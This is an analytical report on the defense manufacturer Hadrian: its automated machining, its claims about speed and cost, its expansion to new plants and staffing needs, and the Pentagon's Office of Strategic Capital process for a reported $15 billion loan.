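Inspectors check the housings against the design using a coordinate measuring machine, which records points on the surface. The housings may still need smoothing, a protective coating, serial numbers and paperwork, and the customer often inspects them again on arrival. *Hadrian*, a 2025 Contrary Research profile by Rudansky, Harrison and Senthil, says that quality control and finishing can take up to 90 percent of the time from order to delivery.

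Scarce skilled labor is needed mostly for programming, clamping, set-up and adjustment, while much of an order's calendar time goes to inspection, finishing and waiting. If a ten-week order spends nine weeks in inspection and finishing, a machine that cut metal instantly would save less than one week.

### The same part at Hadrian

Hadrian buys its cutting machines from Hermle, an established manufacturer, and builds the software and handling systems around them. Power insists on standard equipment. He argues that in a shop with 40 different machines, each one runs different code, and the software becomes too complicated to automate.

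When the order for the housings arrives, Hadrian's software reviews the design, recommends whether to take the job, and proposes a price and delivery date. People still supervised this in February 2024, when four manufacturing engineers were using the software to review customers' drawings. Other software then produces the G-code. Rudansky and colleagues say the programming takes a couple of hours, after which the machine can usually run unattended overnight.

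Hadrian leaves the clamping to people. Its staff told Not Boring in 2022 that a couple of PhDs might need five years to develop software that decides how to hold a part, whereas a trained person finds it fairly easy. The software may have improved since. A program called Flow schedules the work and breaks each job into steps that technicians follow on a tablet. It also prompts someone to prepare the tools the night before. Machinists said this cut a typical set-up from an hour or more to 20 minutes.

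Robot arms carry material around the factory, and a storage system holds raw metal and finished parts. A laser scans each tool whenever the machine changes tools, and the machine adjusts for wear, so a machinist doesn't have to judge it by eye. In 2024 Forbes described machines in Torrance still making parts after their operators had gone home, so unattended running is better documented than most of what Hadrian advertises.

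The technicians' role is less clear. Power has said that the only manual job left is to put the block of metal on and press go. But in its job advertisement *CNC Machining Technicians & Operators*, Hadrian asks for "hands-on expertise" and lists setting up machines, loading tools and clamps, watching tolerances and inspecting finished parts. Those tasks are much of an ordinary machinist's job, so the factory may still need some experienced people alongside its trainees. Power said in 2024 that experts step in when something goes wrong.

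Hadrian aims to automate 70 to 80 percent of the work and has never tried to automate all of it. Power thinks automating the rest would take a decade. He could learn from Plethora, a startup that raised $35 million for automated machining and failed. Its investors and former employees say it spent years automating tasks that people could do easily and accepted too many kinds of work. Two of its backers, Founders Fund and Lux Capital, later invested in Hadrian.

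### How much of this is AI

Hadrian calls its factory software Opus. Hadrian's *The Future of American Production* describes it as an "AI-powered platform" that interprets old designs and automates manufacturing and inspection. The name seems to cover the quoting, programming and scheduling tools that Hadrian built earlier. The description is too short to show which of these tools use machine learning, meaning software that learns patterns from examples instead of following rules an engineer wrote.

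Breaking Defense's *How startup Hadrian plans to take over the defense manufacturing world* (2024) describes AI software that converts hand-drawn blueprints into digital ones. This is the clearest case for using machine learning, because nobody could write rules for every style of handwriting and every faded line.

Conventional methods could achieve most of the time savings that Hadrian's staff have described in detail. Fetching tools in advance, moving metal with a robot arm and running a fixed program overnight are ordinary automation. Correcting for a worn tool takes only measurement and subtraction. If the tool has lost five microns, the machine moves it five microns closer. Even the scheduling could rely on conventional simulation.

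Ordinary automation is easier to predict, which might reassure a lender, but it also makes Hadrian easier to copy. Control Design's *Software Eats The Machine World* describes a product range from one supplier, Hexagon, that covers everything from quoting and programming to inspection. The machine shop Factory 33 has set up its commercial programming software to be "fully automated", according to MTDCNC's *Leveraging EdgeCAM for manufacturing excellence*.

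TBPN Digest's *Hadrian CEO Chris Power on autonomous factories, the US manufacturing deficit* (2025), a summary of an interview, reports that Hadrian had to write its own software partly because export controls on defense technology keep useful training data out of public view. This makes sense for a model that must learn from drawings of weapons parts, but it is less convincing for quoting or scheduling, where a shop can already buy good tools. Any advantage Hadrian has there probably comes from running all the tools together in a factory designed for them.

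### Small orders and strict proof

Defense orders are often small, so the cost of preparing each job is spread over only a few parts. Suppose the housing takes 20 hours to plan, program and set up, and each one then takes an hour to cut. In an order of 10,000, the preparation adds about seven seconds per part. In an order of 20, it adds an hour per part, which doubles the work. A buyer who needs a single spare pays for all 20 hours of preparation plus the hour of cutting. Automating the preparation is therefore very valuable for small orders, but every new design can bring a problem the software hasn't handled before.

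The difficulty of automating a part also depends on the metal. Hadrian started with high-precision aluminum parts in a limited range of shapes, because aluminum is easy to cut. Not Boring reported that steel was about 30 percent harder to automate than aluminum, and Inconel, an alloy common in rocket engines, ten times harder. Good results with aluminum satellite parts would therefore be little evidence that Hadrian could automate rocket engine parts.

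It is unclear how varied Hadrian's work is now. Rudansky and colleagues report that the Torrance factory makes 10,000 "unique parts" a month. If each part were a new design that took two hours to program, programming would occupy about 125 people full time, nearly as many as the 130 or so they count in the whole company. The figure more likely refers to individual pieces, or includes many designs that Hadrian had already programmed.

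Aerospace customers also require some dimensions to be accurate to within a few microns, while a human hair is roughly 50 to 120 microns thick. An aluminum housing 20 centimeters long grows by almost five microns for each degree Celsius it warms. A part that passes inspection while still warm from the machine could be too small once it cools, so the factory has to control temperature and inspectors have to know when to distrust a measurement.

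For traceability, the supplier must also keep records that connect each finished part to its batch of metal, the machine and program that cut it, and its inspection results. If a batch of aluminum is faulty, the missile maker can then find the affected housings without taking apart every missile. Software is well suited to this record keeping, and Hadrian has automated much of it.

Qualification is harder to speed up. Before regular deliveries begin, the customer checks that the supplier can make the part correctly, and may also have to approve the production method. A new machine, program or factory can require repeating some of those checks. This could conflict with the way Hadrian works, because Power has said its engineers change the operators' workflow "every second day". Changing how a tool cuts the metal could matter to a customer, though rearranging the instructions on a tablet may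 not.

Submarine parts face especially strict rules. The Navy created its Submarine Safety Program, SUBSAFE, after the USS *Thresher* sank in 1963 with everyone aboard. Whatever software they use, suppliers have to document that the materials and work on parts that keep the sea out meet the Navy's requirements. Defense One's *Navy bets $900M on automated factories to boost submarine production* (2026) reports that, as of March 2026, Hadrian planned to tune Opus to those rules at its new plant in Alabama, according to Power.

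Hadrian says its factories go online in under six months, but it expects the Alabama plant to take 18 to 24 months to reach full production, after qualification and initial production, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Hadrian opens ‘Factory of the Future’ in Alabama*. Qualification also helps explain this difference, because a factory can be online long before it delivers approved parts in quantity.

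### Factories-as-a-Service

Hadrian sells its capacity in three ways. A customer can order individual parts. It can also reserve a group of machines for its own work, which Hadrian calls Manufacturing-as-a-Service. Under Factories-as-a-Service, Hadrian designs and operates a whole factory for a component, an assembly or a complete product.

In *What We Build*, Hadrian also offers to install production lines and trained operators inside a customer's own plant. *Startup Hadrian Uses AI And Robotics* (Insinna, 2026), a reprint of a July 2025 article, adds that Hadrian would help prime contractors improve their existing lines. Improving existing lines may be much harder than installing new ones. Power founded Hadrian partly because he had concluded that upgrading old factories rarely works, and a new standard line avoids more of that difficulty, even in an old building.

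A dedicated factory makes automation easier because it can produce fewer designs in larger numbers. If the housing order grew from 20 to 20,000 a year, Hadrian could justify the work of perfecting every step. But success there, like Foxconn's with phones, would be weak evidence that Hadrian can automate small, varied orders.

Hadrian advertises this arrangement as giving the customer committed capacity without overhead. Power also told reporters that robots can stand idle until orders surge, so the company doesn't have to hire and fire people. The military would like that reserve, but either the customer has to pay to finance the idle machines through a standing fee or Hadrian has to pay from its own funds.

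### From machining to whole products

Hadrian's first factories did precision machining. Power then announced plans to add welding, casting and additive manufacturing (3D printing), according to SiliconANGLE's *Hadrian gets $260M in funding to accelerate defense industry manufacturing automation* (2025). The same month, Hadrian said it could support everything "from components to assemblies to complete platforms". The Alabama plant is supposed to handle machining, welding, fabrication, assembly and testing, with 80 percent of the work automated. Two more Navy plants will focus on castings, forgings and other critical materials. The Robot Report's *Hadrian raises funding for automated manufacturing, bringing valuation to $1.6B* (2026) describes a new additive manufacturing division that expected its first capacity during 2026.

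Welding, casting, forging and 3D printing can go wrong in ways that machining usually doesn't. A CNC machine cuts a part from a solid block and mostly leaves the inside of the metal unchanged, so if the block was sound and the dimensions are right, the part is probably good. Welding melts the metal where two pieces meet, which can trap gas, start cracks or warp the whole structure as it cools. In casting, molten metal shrinks as it hardens and may leave hollow spots. A forging press squeezes hot metal into shape, and the part's strength depends on the temperature and on how the metal flows. A 3D printer that melts metal powder layer by layer can leave tiny pores.

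Such a part can have perfect dimensions and still fail under load, so checking it with a coordinate measuring machine isn't enough. Inspectors use X-rays, ultrasound and other non-destructive testing (NDT) to look for hidden flaws without cutting the part open. Hadrian is recruiting for this work in its job advertisement *NDT Engineer Special Projects*, and was also looking for forging workers in March 2026. These advertisements show that Hadrian is building up the new skills, but not how far it has got.

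Johns Hopkins APL (2025) reported that doubts about reliability had held back 3D printing for crucial military hardware. In August 2026, the Navy issued new technical requirements for printed metal submarine parts, which it expects to remove administrative and engineering hurdles to approval (U.S. Navy, *Navy Removes Bureaucratic Barriers to Accelerate 3D Printing and Accelerate Submarine Lethality*, 2026). Hadrian's additive division could benefit if its printers produce sound metal every time.

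In assembly, small errors add up. If ten parts in a row are each a tenth of a millimeter too long, the row is a millimeter too long, even if each part passed inspection.

Some of what Hadrian has learned should carry over to other kinds of manufacturing. A welding shop also needs quotes, schedules, records and clear instructions for new workers. In 2022 Not Boring suggested that Hadrian's methods could eventually work for 10 to 20 other types of manufacturing, which seems plausible for the office work. But Hadrian would have to learn how to weld a thick steel joint or cool a casting from people who have done it, and then from many trial runs.

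Hadrian is also giving up some of the focus that distinguished it from Plethora. It benefited early on from making a narrow range of aluminum parts, and it now wants to weld, cast, forge, 3D-print and assemble as well. It could still succeed, and it has far more money than Plethora ever had. But its machining record is only modest evidence that it could run the munitions and drone factories covered by the proposed loan.

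### Ten times faster and half the price

Claims about the factories' speed differ. Hadrian's *Forging Technicians & Operators* (2026) says the company's factories help customers manufacture "up to 10x faster and up to 2x cheaper". *Advanced manufacturing for aerospace & defense*, an undated page from the venture capital firm Shrug, gives the same halving of cost but puts the speed at three to four times.

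In the 2022 article, "ten times faster" referred to the time from bid to shipment, and the article said Hadrian still had to ship its first parts on time and on budget. By 2025 the company claimed to deliver in one to three weeks, while typical shops took four to sixteen. On those figures, Hadrian would be about four times faster for the quickest orders and five times faster for the slowest. Its stated goal of cutting 20 weeks to three would make it nearly seven times faster. These gains would still be impressive if the figures are accurate. The claim of "up to" ten times could be true if a single order was that fast.

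A short delivery time may also reflect idle machines. A new factory with spare capacity can start on the housings today, while a busy competitor has six weeks of other work to finish first. Hadrian would look much faster even if both shops needed the same number of hours per part, and its advantage would shrink as it took on more orders. For a country short of missiles, how many good parts a factory can make in a year matters more than how quickly it can deliver one small order.

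Hadrian's figures for machine use don't quite fit together either. Power said in 2024 that its equipment ran 75 to 80 percent of the time, compared with a usual 30 percent in aerospace. That is about two and a half times the usual rate. The same month, Hadrian told Breaking Defense that its workers got four times the uptime from machines with a tenth of the labor. Four times 30 percent is 120 percent, so the two claims must be based on different baselines or definitions.

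The labor claim has a similar problem. Hadrian says each worker looks after five or six machines, compared with an industry standard of two workers per machine. That alone would raise output per worker ten to twelve times, in line with Power's claim of tenfold productivity. If each machine also ran two and a half times as long, output per worker would be at least 25 times the industry's, which Hadrian doesn't claim. The discrepancy may be because Hadrian's ratio leaves out people such as programmers and inspectors, while the industry's includes them.

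Halving the cost requires more than replacing machinists. If labor made up 40 percent of the cost of a housing (an invented share), cutting 90 percent of the labor would reduce the total by 36 percent. The rest would have to come from cheaper metal, busier machines or fewer rejected parts. Hadrian would also have to pay for its robots and software engineers. Low prices wouldn't prove that its costs were low, because a startup can use investors' money to sell at a loss while it looks for customers. In 2022 the company reported efficiency gains of 40 percent and expected 70 percent within one to two years. In October 2025 Rudansky and colleagues still gave a figure of about 40 percent, though they may have been repeating an old number.

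All these figures come from Hadrian or people with a financial interest in it. Repeat business provides some indirect evidence. Power told Breaking Defense in 2024 that 80 percent of revenue came from production contracts lasting three to seven years, and that customers often awarded large contracts after trying Hadrian once or twice. Companies that inspect every delivery would be unlikely to return after receiving bad parts, though in a shortage they might return to a supplier that was merely adequate.

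A proper test would send the same designs, in the same quantities, to Hadrian and to a good automated competitor. Comparing Hadrian with a shop that still schedules by email would mostly show the value of buying modern software. The test should include small orders of unfamiliar parts and exclude parts Hadrian buys through Atlas, its network of outside suppliers, because Hadrian's own factories don't make them.

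The most useful measure would be the full cost of each part the customer accepts, including machines, software and rejected work. Yield, the share of parts that pass inspection the first time, matters a great deal when machines run overnight, because an undetected fault at 8 p.m. can ruin everything cut before morning. On-time delivery should be measured against the date Hadrian first promised, since a supplier could otherwise improve its record by moving its deadlines. Machine use should count only hours spent making good parts, with reserve capacity that customers pay for listed separately. Output per worker should count engineers and inspectors as workers.

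Much of this information probably already exists. Hadrian's software tracks each job from order to shipment, and its customers keep records of late and rejected parts. The Pentagon could ask for both sets of records before agreeing to lend.

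## Whether Hadrian can build and staff a dozen more factories

Some Pentagon staff doubted that Hadrian could expand and hire fast enough and had other concerns about the company, according to ProPublica. Neither the Pentagon nor Hadrian has published a construction schedule, so it is unclear how fast the company would have to grow. A well-funded manufacturer could reasonably aim to open twelve factories over ten years, but any company would find it hard to open them all by 2030.

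Hadrian reportedly replied that the loan was meant for a consortium to build the factories, which addresses hiring only indirectly. Established manufacturers would bring managers and some workers, but they are short of machinists too. Hadrian has long said that it can staff its factories by using its software and training workers in 30 days, a claim that Hadrian (2026) repeated when the company opened its Alabama plant.

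Hadrian also has a short record of opening factories, and the promises it made in July 2025 are specific enough to check.

### Torrance and Mesa

In July 2025 Hadrian operated one 100,000-square-foot factory in Torrance, near Los Angeles. It announced Factory 3 in Mesa, Arizona, and began looking for a 400,000-square-foot headquarters, which it said would support "the rapid hiring of thousands of employees". It expected both to be fully operational by January 2026.

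The Mesa plant seems to have opened close to that date. IMPO's *Hadrian Opens AI-Powered Manufacturing Facility in Arizona*, an undated trade report, describes a 290,000-square-foot plant that had cost $200 million and was already in production. Hadrian had planned 270,000 square feet at the same price. More than 350 jobs were due to follow in early 2026, so the plant probably opened around the turn of the year with only some of its staff.

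This is the best evidence that Hadrian can expand quickly, but it is limited. Hadrian had chosen the site before the announcement, a software hub takes up part of the floor, and "in production" could mean anything from a full factory to a few machines cutting their first orders.

It is harder to tell whether Hadrian has built its planned headquarters. By March 2026 the company had a second site in Torrance, and its three sites in California and Arizona covered about 600,000 square feet. Subtracting Mesa and the original factory leaves 210,000 to 230,000 square feet for the second Torrance site, a little over half the size of the planned headquarters. The site may be a smaller headquarters or another factory. Faisal reports that Hadrian now plans a million-square-foot research plant in the San Francisco Bay Area, so the company may have changed its plans rather than simply missed its date.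 Neither the July 2025 announcement nor the March 2026 one gives a cost or a number of jobs for Torrance.

### What the Navy is paying for

On 20 March 2026 Hadrian opened Factory 4 in Cherokee, Alabama, under a partnership with the Navy worth more than $2.4 billion. The Navy is contributing $900 million, which Congress provided in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the 2025 tax and spending law. The other $1.5 billion is private capital.

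Accounts differ on what the $2.4 billion covers. Defense Daily's *Hadrian Launches AI-Powered Maritime Industrial Base Factory, Starts with Sub Focus* says it covers three factories, of which Alabama is the first. Business Alabama's *Hadrian opens new Navy submarine facility in the Shoals* says the whole sum is going into the Alabama plant, and Hadrian's own press release calls that plant a "$2.4 billion public-private facility". The money probably covers three factories, since Defense Daily's reporter had heard Power explain the deal the day before the opening, but Alabama could still take most of it.

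The Alabama plant will make parts, assemblies and finished products for Virginia-class and Columbia-class submarines. Hadrian says the industry identified these products as the ones that most affect when a submarine is finished. One of the other two plants will be a foundry for castings and forgings. Neither Hadrian's release nor the U.S. Navy's *Advanced Shipbuilding 'Factory of the Future' Opens in Alabama* (2026) lists the parts or gives a yearly quantity, so an outsider can't tell how much the plant has to make to reach "full-rate production".

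The Navy expects full production 18 to 24 months after the project's start, and Hadrian promises it within 24 months of the contract award. If both periods began in March 2026, full production is due between September 2027 and March 2028. But Hadrian's promise covers only the first phase of the plant, and construction of other parts of the site was still to come. Defense Daily reported an earlier goal of producing submarine parts within a year. The Navy also expects the facilities to "operate sustainably" by the third year, which presumably means that sales of parts will cover their running costs.

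John Phelan, then the Navy secretary, said that Hadrian's $1.5 billion "comes in first" and that the Navy's $900 million would follow as the company showed results. He called this "investing in outcomes, not promises", according to Business Alabama. If the contract works as he described, Hadrian and its backers would lose money before the Navy did. That is stricter than a loan that pays for construction in advance, though the Pentagon could write similar conditions into a loan.

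It also puts a heavy demand on Hadrian's funds. *Hadrian: Company Profile*, on the website Robotics Press, puts the private capital behind the company at a little over $700 million as of about March 2026, which is less than half of what the Navy partnership requires. Hadrian then raised its $1.37 billion in August. A week later the company added a $360 million revolving credit facility, according to Wilson (2026), in *Hadrian Closes $360MM Revolving Credit Facility with Lender Syndicate*. (A revolving facility works like a credit card, in that the company can borrow, repay and borrow again up to a limit.)

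The August money totals $1.73 billion. If all of the $1.5 billion for the Navy has to come out of it, about $230 million remains, enough for one more factory like Mesa. Hadrian could have more available for new factories, because it had some money before August, it can spread the $1.5 billion over several years, and other investors or equipment lenders may be supplying part of it.

The credit facility also shows roughly how much private lenders were willing to commit in one deal. The reported Pentagon loan is about 42 times as large.

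### The Alabama plant since March

Factory 4 occupies a former railcar plant of 2.2 million square feet. Business Alabama reports that several manufacturers had moved in and left before AE Industrial Partners, an investment firm, bought the building in January 2026. Hadrian held an opening ceremony there two months later. The company appears to rent the building, since a local congressman thanked the owner for "providing the facility".

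This one building accounts for more than three-quarters of Hadrian's floor space. In August Hadrian reported four facilities covering just under 3 million square feet, up from 100,000 thirteen months earlier. Most of the increase came from moving into this empty building, which is much easier than filling it with working machines.

Hiring for the plant started in September, nearly six months after the opening. Everett (2026) reported in *Hadrian starts hiring at the Shoals submarine plant* that this was the first round and that the company wanted more than 100 employees there by the end of the year. Hadrian has promised up to 1,000 jobs at the site, so 100 employees would be a tenth of the maximum, nine months after the opening.

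Hadrian may have started slowly for reasons other than trouble finding people. A careful company might equip one part of the building first and wait to hire hundreds of technicians until it had machines for them to run. The pay is also attractive, at $35 an hour, or about $73,000 for a full-time year, according to Everett's article. But the town has only 1,000 people, so the plant will have to draw most of its workers from the wider Shoals region.

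Growing from 100 employees at the end of 2026 to 1,000 by March 2028 would be harder, because Hadrian would have to add a net 60 a month at this one plant. The required pace would be lower if the 1,000 jobs include those from later phases of construction.

Before lending anything, the Pentagon could check in January 2027 whether this plant employs enough people to meet Hadrian's first hiring goal. Approved submarine parts by the spring would be stronger evidence, because they would show that new employees could do the work to the Navy's standard.

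### Red River and the other commitments

News of an Army contract for a manufacturing facility at Red River Army Depot in Texas came on 18 March 2026, two days before the Alabama opening. Robotics Press puts its value at $80 million. Leah, a Substack writer strongly opposed to the Pentagon loan, puts it at $79.4 million and writes that Hadrian was the only bidder, but gives no source. Either amount is less than half of what Mesa cost. It would probably pay for production lines inside the depot or a small plant, but not for a factory as large as those the reported loan would fund.

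In July 2025 Hadrian said it planned to "announce and scale" four to five more facilities over the following year. It announced four (Alabama, the other two Navy plants and Red River), and the second Torrance site may be a fifth. Scaling them has taken longer, and the largest had not begun hiring when that year ended.

Before it builds the twelve factories, Hadrian still has to bring Alabama up to full production, build the other two Navy plants and set up at Red River. It has also agreed to work at Lockheed's site in Grand Prairie. But the reported loan covers submarine components too, so one or two of the twelve could be Navy plants that Hadrian already has to build. If so, the loan would involve less new construction than it seems to, but it might also replace private money that Hadrian had promised the Navy.

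Between July 2025 and August 2026, Hadrian went from one facility to four. At that rate, opening twelve more would take a little over four years. Larger plants would take longer to equip, but with far more money Hadrian could work on more plants at once. The rate counts plants when they open, whether or not they have started production. Among Hadrian's newer plants, only Mesa is publicly known to have started production, and Hadrian has not yet shown that it can run a very large plant at full capacity.

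### Revenue and headcount

Robotics Press, a minor source, counted 382 Hadrian employees in February 2026. The number is probably higher now, after the August share sale and the Alabama hiring. In October 2025 Rudansky and colleagues counted about 130 people in the whole company. If those 130 were still working in California in February, Mesa and all of the company's other recent hiring accounted for about 250. In that case Mesa could not yet have had its promised 350 employees, although it may have reached that number since.

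Going from 130 to 382 employees in four months means adding about 63 people a month, which would be fast for a company of this size. But the 130 figure may have been out of date by October, in which case Hadrian grew more slowly.

Hadrian's revenue is much less clear. Leah writes that its "last reported revenue" was $30 million but gives no date or source, so the figure is useful only as a rough guess. Hadrian said in July 2025 that it had grown tenfold in a year, but did not specify whether it meant sales, orders or output. Tenfold growth is also much easier to achieve from a small base.

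If Hadrian's 2025 revenue was about $30 million, it brought in roughly $79,000 for each of its February employees, slightly more than one Alabama technician's annual pay. After wages, that would leave almost nothing for metal, machines or rent. A company that hires well ahead of its orders can operate this way for a while, as its investors know. A lender would worry more, because interest at 5 percent on a fully drawn $15 billion loan would be $750 million a year, or 25 times that revenue.

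The $980 million in Navy and Army awards from March is significant, but it isn't the same as a year's sales. The Navy's $900 million is for scaling up factories, and Hadrian will receive it over time if it performs. The value of signed orders for parts and the profit on each would be a better guide to whether Hadrian can repay the loan. Hadrian has not disclosed either figure in its announcements, and as a private company it does not have to publish its accounts. Its output is almost as hard to judge, because the 10,000 parts a month from Torrance could be simple brackets or expensive valves.

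### What $15 billion would buy

The loan would average $1.25 billion per plant. That is about six times the cost of the Mesa plant and about one and a half times the Navy partnership's average of $0.8 billion for each of three plants.

The simplest staffing estimate, 4,200 people, assumes that each of the dozen plants would employ 350, as Mesa does, even though each would cost far more than Mesa. A $1.25 billion plant with 350 workers would cost about $3.6 million per job, compared with $570,000 at Mesa. It would be more consistent to calculate the cost per job at Hadrian's existing projects and divide $15 billion by that figure.

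| Basis for the estimate | Cost per plant | Jobs per plant | Cost per job | Jobs for $15 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mesa | $0.2 billion | 350 | $0.57 million | about 26,000 |
| Alabama, if it gets a third of the Navy partnership's money | $0.8 billion | 1,000 | $0.8 million | about 19,000 |
| Alabama, if it gets all of the money | $2.4 billion | 1,000 | $2.4 million | about 6,000 |

The staff's concern about hiring looks much more serious at the high end of this range. Finding 4,200 or 6,000 workers across twelve locations would be difficult but imaginable. To reach 26,000, Hadrian would have to recruit about 68 times its February workforce, in trades where employers already can't fill their vacancies.

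At Mesa's cost per square foot, $15 billion would pay for roughly 20 to 22 million square feet. That is about seven times Hadrian's current floor space, which includes the mostly unfilled building in Alabama.

None of these estimates is reliable enough to show that $15 billion is too much. The $200 million figure for Mesa may leave out the building, if Hadrian rents it, and any machines Hadrian adds later. Foundries and munitions lines need different equipment from a machining plant, and some of it is very expensive. The loan might also cover several years of wages and materials. The job figures are Hadrian's own forecasts, and the Alabama figure is an upper limit.

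The loan may not cover the full cost of the plants. Lenders commonly want borrowers to put in some of their own money. If Hadrian and its partners had to provide a fifth of the total and the loan of $15 billion covered the rest, the twelve plants would cost $18.75 billion. The companies would have to find $3.75 billion, more than twice what Hadrian raised and arranged to borrow in August.

If the loan is for plants much bigger than Mesa, then Mesa's quick opening is weaker evidence that Hadrian could build them on time.

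### Hiring thousands of people

If Hadrian needs only the 4,200 workers, plus 1,000 for Alabama, its workforce would have to grow to about 5,600, including its February staff. Adding 63 employees a month, Hadrian would take almost seven years to reach that number. But companies usually hire faster as they grow, because they have more recruiters and more people who can train others. If Hadrian doubled its workforce every year, it would reach 5,600 around the start of 2030, just in time for the earliest date in Power's warning about Taiwan. Adding 26,000 people for the new plants instead would take until 2032.

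A startup with plenty of money can double its workforce four years in a row, but at any given time about half its employees would have been there less than a year. Software companies can often tolerate that, but in a factory making submarine parts, a new technician may not recognize a faulty process until it has produced a month of scrap.

Thirty-day training, if the claim is true, would help a great deal with staffing technician jobs, but much less with finding people to design the process, approve a weld or manage the plant. If one employee in eleven had to be an experienced engineer, inspector or manager (an invented share, and perhaps a low one), the 4,200 would include about 380 such people, as many as Hadrian's entire workforce in February 2026. Hadrian would also need many of them before the technicians arrived, to set up the lines.

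Hadrian would also have to replace workers who leave. If a fifth of the 4,200 quit each year, which is again only an illustration, it would need to hire 840 people annually to stay the same size. Quick training would be most valuable here, because a plant that can replace a technician in a month loses little when one leaves.

Twelve sites would be easier to staff than one huge site if Hadrian spread them across regions with different employers. Most areas could supply 350 workers at $35 an hour. Mesa's ratio of workers to investment suggests that a $1.25 billion plant would need 2,000, which would make it a major employer almost anywhere. The staff's doubts are therefore reasonable on the public evidence, but a list of proposed locations with a hiring plan for each could resolve many of them.

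### Anduril and General Dynamics

The defense company Anduril is building a factory, Arsenal-1, near Columbus, Ohio. WIRED reports that it will cost about $1 billion, close to the average for one Hadrian plant, and that Anduril expects to hire 4,000 people there by 2035. State and local economic development officials approved nearly $800 million in grants and tax credits for the project.

Anduril already has about ten factories and around 30 offices, so it starts with much more experience than Hadrian. Yet it has given itself until 2035 to hire about as many people as the 4,200 Hadrian would need for twelve plants staffed like the one in Mesa. Anduril may hire faster than this, because a company that promises jobs in return for tax credits has good reason to choose a date it can easily meet. The comparison still suggests that hiring 4,200 workers in three or four years would be unusually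 fast, even for an established company.

Arsenal-1 is also a reason to doubt the low staffing estimates. At Arsenal-1's cost of $250,000 per job, $15 billion would correspond to 60,000 workers. Hadrian would need fewer if its automation works as it claims. If the automation falls short, Hadrian will probably have to hire more people than it planned, in the same places and by the same deadline.

The Army-funded artillery factory run by General Dynamics is more discouraging, because the company had decades of experience and the Army badly wanted the shells. ProPublica reconstructed how the project went wrong from interviews with 36 current and former employees of the company, the Army, the Pentagon and the White House. General Dynamics disputes that account and, according to an inspector general's report, said it had "met or exceeded requirements".

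More workers would not have made up for the Army's decision to pay for unproven machines. Hadrian faces less of this risk in ordinary machining, where it buys proven cutting machines and has several years of experience. The risk is greater at its planned foundry and in any munitions plant that has to shape metal as well as cut it.

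## What the lending law allows and who bears a loss

If a dozen new factories took longer to staff than Hadrian expected, loan payments could come due before the plants had enough to sell. Congress wrote several rules to protect the Office of Strategic Capital (OSC) from loans with that kind of risk. Pentagon officials can waive a few of the rules that look strict and have wide discretion in interpreting others.

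### How the office came to lend

Lloyd Austin, President Biden's defense secretary, set up the OSC in December 2022. A year later Congress wrote the office into law and gave it lending powers, according to the Department of Defense's *Office of Strategic Capital Announces Release of Fiscal Year 2025 Investment Strategy*. Those powers, now in section 149 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, are part of a pilot program, and the OSC can't make new loans after 1 October 2028 unless Congress extends the program.

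The Office of Strategic Capital initially offered loans of $10 million to $150 million for equipment and manufacturing (*OSC Credit Program Equipment Finance Flyer*, 2024). The program had $984 million available, and more than 200 applicants asked for a total of $8.9 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Strategic Capital* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress.

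The tax and spending law of July 2025 greatly increased the scale of lending. According to the text in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation, the law provided $1 billion to support up to $100 billion in loans and guarantees, and another $500 million to support up to $100 billion for critical minerals and related industries. For fiscal year 2026, Congress added $97.8 million to support a further $4.4 billion.

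Defense Daily's *Pentagon Office Of Strategic Capital Expanding, Focusing On Loans* reports that David Lorch, the OSC's director, put the office's lending authority at "over $210 billion" and said the office was concentrating on loans of $1 billion to $5 billion. A $15 billion loan to Hadrian would fit under the general $100 billion limit, but it would be three times the top of that range.

### Who decides

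Congress gave the lending power to the secretary of defense, "acting through the Director". The director chooses among applications and must consider how much a project would help national security or the economy, whether the loan would speed it up, and how likely the borrower is to repay. Hadrian has a good argument on national security. It would have more trouble showing which factories it couldn't build soon with private money. The staff's doubts about hiring are directly relevant to whether Hadrian would repay the loan.

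Lorch has held the job since November 2025 and is also a senior adviser to Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg, according to the Department of War's biography, *David Lorch*. Lorch was previously a managing director at Cerberus, Feinberg's former firm, where he invested in supply-chain technology. Before that, he spent twelve years at Kohlberg & Company, another investment firm. Feinberg has been deputy secretary since March 2025 and oversees the department's daily management, according to the Department of Defense's *Stephen A. Feinberg*.

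Lorch's experience should help him judge a large industrial loan. But he would be deciding on it while advising Feinberg, the Pentagon's second most senior official, so he might find it hard to refuse a loan that Feinberg wanted. Neither man's view of the Hadrian proposal is public.

The Cato Institute reports that Feinberg says he divested his interests in Cerberus before entering government, and that several other former Cerberus executives now hold important Pentagon posts. But in a letter to Feinberg about a different program, Senator Warren referred to his "continuing financial relationships with Cerberus". *Pentagon Weighs Loan of Up to $15 Billion to Hadrian Automation* does not list Cerberus among Hadrian's August investors. The public evidence shows that people with ties to Cerberus have influence over Pentagon lending, but not that Feinberg or Lorch would profit from this loan.

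The White House also has a formal role, because its Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has to release the money. OMB's records list the OSC's loans individually. A White House signature on the funding for Hadrian would therefore be routine and would not by itself suggest that anyone had intervened.

Congress doesn't vote on individual loans. The Pentagon has to notify the defense committees within 30 days after it uses a loan or guarantee, so they might not learn of a loan to Hadrian until after the OSC had signed it. The Pentagon must also send them a yearly report on the program, but the Congressional Research Service notes that it doesn't have to make the report public.

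### From application to repayment

The Office of Strategic Capital (OSC) used a two-part application for its first loans. A company could begin by consulting the office informally about whether it qualified, according to *OSC NOFA Application (Part 1)* (2024). In the first part, the office screened applicants on their credit, their readiness to buy equipment and how soon they could bring a product to market, according to the law blog Inside Government Contracts (2024). The office would also consider whether an applicant was modernizing an existing factory or building a new one, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2025). Hadrian might have scored poorly on that criterion, since it prefers new production lines.

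Applicants who passed the screening could submit the second part only if the OSC invited them. The office then carried out due diligence on the project's finances, engineering, legal position and environmental effects, and settled the interest rate and repayment period. It is unclear whether Hadrian has gone through any version of this process.

To do due diligence on twelve factories, the OSC would need outside engineers and accountants as well as its own staff. Since December 2025, the office has been able to have applicants pay these advisers directly. This saves public money and is probably unavoidable for such a large project. But if Hadrian is paying the engineers who assess its hiring plan, the OSC should choose them and receive their findings first.

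The next step is the conditional commitment. At the Energy Department, which has a much older lending program, due diligence comes before the commitment, according to its *Getting to Know LPO* (2023). The OSC seems to leave more of the checking until afterwards. When it announced its commitment to Performance Drone Works, the drone maker still had to satisfy "financial, legal, technical, and other due diligence requirements", according to the Department of War's *The Office of Strategic Capital Signs $820 Million Conditional Loan Commitment*. A similar announcement about Hadrian would therefore not mean the OSC had resolved its staff's doubts.

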